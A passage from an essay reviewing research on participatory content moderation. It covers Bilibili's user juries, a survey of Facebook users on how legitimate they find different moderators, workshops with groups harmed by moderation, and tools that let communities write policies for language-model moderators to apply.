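Most of those votes are probably unnecessary. Suppose 60% of all members would remove a comment, and they vote independently. A panel of 300 would almost always vote for removal, and a panel of 51 would do so about 93% of the time. Bilibili could take 51 votes first and ask for more only if the result was close.

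Bilibili kept control of the rules, the software and the choice of cases. Of Shang's 242 cases, 198 concerned entertainment or daily life, and none concerned politically sensitive topics. Shang attributes this partly to Chinese law and to the company's review of videos before publication. Bilibili also uses the votes to improve its detection software and sometimes revises the outcome of a controversial case. Users therefore have real power over disputes such as whether a rude remark about a cartoon stays up, but not over questions on which they might seriously disagree with the company or the state. Weibo, Douyin and other Chinese platforms have adopted similar committees.

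### Do onlookers trust a jury?

Committees like this might be worth the effort if people accept a decision from other users more readily than one from a company. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 93 American Facebook users. Each participant saw four real posts on divisive subjects. For each post, they read that Facebook had removed it or left it up, and that the decision was made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. The researchers had in fact assigned both the decision and the decider at random.

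Participants then rated the process on five questions, including whether it was trustworthy and whether Facebook should keep using it. Their answers add up to a score between 5 and 25. At the end, they named the process they found most trustworthy and the one they found most impartial.

| Who decided | Score compared with the average | Named most trustworthy | Named most impartial |
|---|---|---|---|
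| Expert panel | +1.14 | 41% | 28% |
| Paid contractor | +0.09 | 14% | 9% |
| Jury of users | −0.55 | 28% | 18% |
| Algorithm | −0.68 | 30% | 51% |

Pan and colleagues had predicted that the jury would score higher than the expert panel, but the panel scored statistically significantly higher than both the jury and the algorithm. No other differences in the scores were statistically significant. About 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% thought that random selection was not enough vetting. However, 42% said that several moderators are more trustworthy or impartial than one.

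Whether people agreed with a decision affected their ratings far more than who had made it. People who agreed most strongly rated the decision-maker about 7.4 points higher than people who disagreed most strongly, four times the gap between the expert panel and the algorithm. By these figures, someone who fully agrees with an algorithm's decision would rate the algorithm 5 or 6 points higher than someone who fully disagrees with an expert panel would rate the panel. A platform can't expect a better process to win over many of the people it rules against.

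This suggests that juries may not make unpopular decisions acceptable, but it doesn't refute the argument for sharing power. The experiment measured whether people regard a process as legitimate, and the argument is about whether they have good reason to. People might trust an expert panel that ignores their interests more than a jury that protects them.

The participants also had no part in the decisions they rated, and the survey described each process only briefly. Only 3% were Black and 80% were White, so the study reveals very little about how frequent targets of abuse would see a jury of their own community. Attitudes to algorithms may also have changed since the survey, which took place before most people had used a chatbot. And because the decisions were random, the study couldn't show which process decides more accurately or how much work each would take.

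### Designing rules without the power to adopt them

For *Contestability For Content Moderation* (2021), Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues held nine online workshops in June 2020 with 33 people from groups that moderation had already harmed. Three workshops were for people of colour, three for LGBTQ+ people and three for artists, whose nudes platforms often remove. The participants of colour discussed Francie Latour, the woman who had repeated a stranger's racist abuse of her sons. Facebook deleted her post within 20 minutes, after only two friends had replied.

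Participants first wrote a report card for the platform, choosing which qualities to grade. Of the 33 participants, 20 chose something to do with inclusion, 19 something to do with competence, such as accuracy or consistency, and 10 mentioned fairness or equality. People harmed by moderation evidently also want it to work properly, and a participatory process that made more mistakes would probably disappoint many of them.

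They then designed their own systems. Some wanted randomly chosen users to vote on what a platform should allow, while others preferred elected boards. Many wanted to reach a human who could explain a decision. One participant designed a magic mug that would send users' complaints to the mugs of Instagram's board members, who would have to discuss them.

The participants raised most of the standard objections to their own ideas. They expected majorities to outvote minorities, extremists to volunteer and ordinary people to skip their turn. One warned that if everybody had to take part, nobody would use the site. They also disagreed about who can speak for others. A Black man in his late forties said even a 22-year-old Black man has different experiences from his, while others thought people could learn enough about a group to judge fairly.

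None of this changed any platform's rules. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they could not enforce the participants' proposals, so the workshops are evidence of what people want but not of what happens when they get it. The groups were small and self-selected. Thirty of the 96 people who answered the first survey belonged to one of the communities but either couldn't find a time or didn't turn up. Nobody in the workshops identified as non-binary, although three of the workshops were about LGBTQ+ users.

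Asking for explanations may not be enough to make a process seem fair either. Atreja and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and others that found no difference in perceived fairness between several kinds of appeal. But those appeals were hypothetical and always failed. Agreement with the outcome mattered so much in the Facebook survey that it would be surprising if a better form of appeal had satisfied people when it still failed.

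### Writing the policy that a model applies

Language models that can apply a written policy have made it much easier to let affected people set the rules. Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective, took up this idea after users complained that the tool's general toxicity scores missed problems specific to their communities.

In *Collective Intelligence Online*, Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) describe how Jigsaw and a research firm studied 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky. The researchers spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 ordinary members, and watched some moderators discuss cases in private channels. Nine moderators then met with Jigsaw's engineers for two days. The resulting prototype lets moderators write their guidelines in plain language and scores each comment by how well it fits those guidelines. A major platform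 has since tested the prototype.

According to the study, a written rule may be a poor guide to what a community wants. One forum banned self-promotion but allowed it on Fridays. A UFO discussion group deliberately relaxed its rules in a separate channel for conflicts. Moderators regularly looked at a user's profile, earlier posts and neighbouring threads before removing anything. Many also thought the most meaningful part of the job was coaching people and encouraging good behaviour, which took time they didn't have.

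Many moderators distrusted the project because of its connection to AI and a technology company. Their views on accuracy also depended on the circumstances. One moderator, from an area prone to natural disasters, would accept an overzealous model during a hurricane, when the whole moderation team might lose electricity. A company could not have inferred this preference from labelled data.

Google kept control of the model and the product, and the nine people at the workshop were all moderators. Ordinary members were interviewed but didn't help design the tool. A system that follows the moderators' guidelines perfectly may still give members no say, especially in a community where the moderators appoint one another.

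Writing a policy that a model applies correctly is also harder than writing one for people. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) studied this in an experiment where participants acted as policy designers for a new platform. They wrote instructions for a language model to allow harsh criticism but filter out personal attacks, slurs and serious unverified accusations, and could use their own judgement about where to draw the line. With the full system, they could generate test comments, see variations on any comment the model got wrong, and get suggestions for improving the instructions. In the comparison condition, they had to invent every test themselves.

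Testing like this would help a community that wants to protect the tram post. Its members could write an exception for quoted slurs, then try it on a post that condemns the slur, one that doesn't, and one by a harasser who pretends to quote somebody. But suggestions from software carry the same risk as Lai's word list. People may accept a wording because the software suggested it, and end up with a policy that is easy for the model to apply but isn't quite what they meant.

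Communities also change their rules often, and older classifiers couldn't keep up. In *Asking For It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) trained small models to take a comment and the community's full list of rules and pick the rule the comment breaks, if any. They used about 91,000 comments from Reddit and Lemmy, a volunteer-run alternative that publishes its moderators' decisions. The models did better than earlier ones on unfamiliar communities and rules, though worse than they did on familiar ones. A community could therefore vote for a new rule and have the software apply it, imperfectly, the next day.

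Even so, the members would not fully control what the rule means. The models learned from moderators' past removals, so past enforcement would influence how they apply a new rule. General language models have tendencies of their own, and Neumann and colleagues argue that a policy in a prompt can't fully govern what a model does.

A policy that people can read and edit lets them correct some failures, but definitions alone can't supply the context needed to judge reclaimed slurs. All the systems in *Policy Over Purpose* did worst on language reclaimed by Black people, and those built specifically for moderation had no clear advantage over general ones. The moderators in Jigsaw's study got the context by looking up the post's author. A community that writes an exception for reclaimed slurs may therefore also need a rule that sends those posts to someone who can look up the author.
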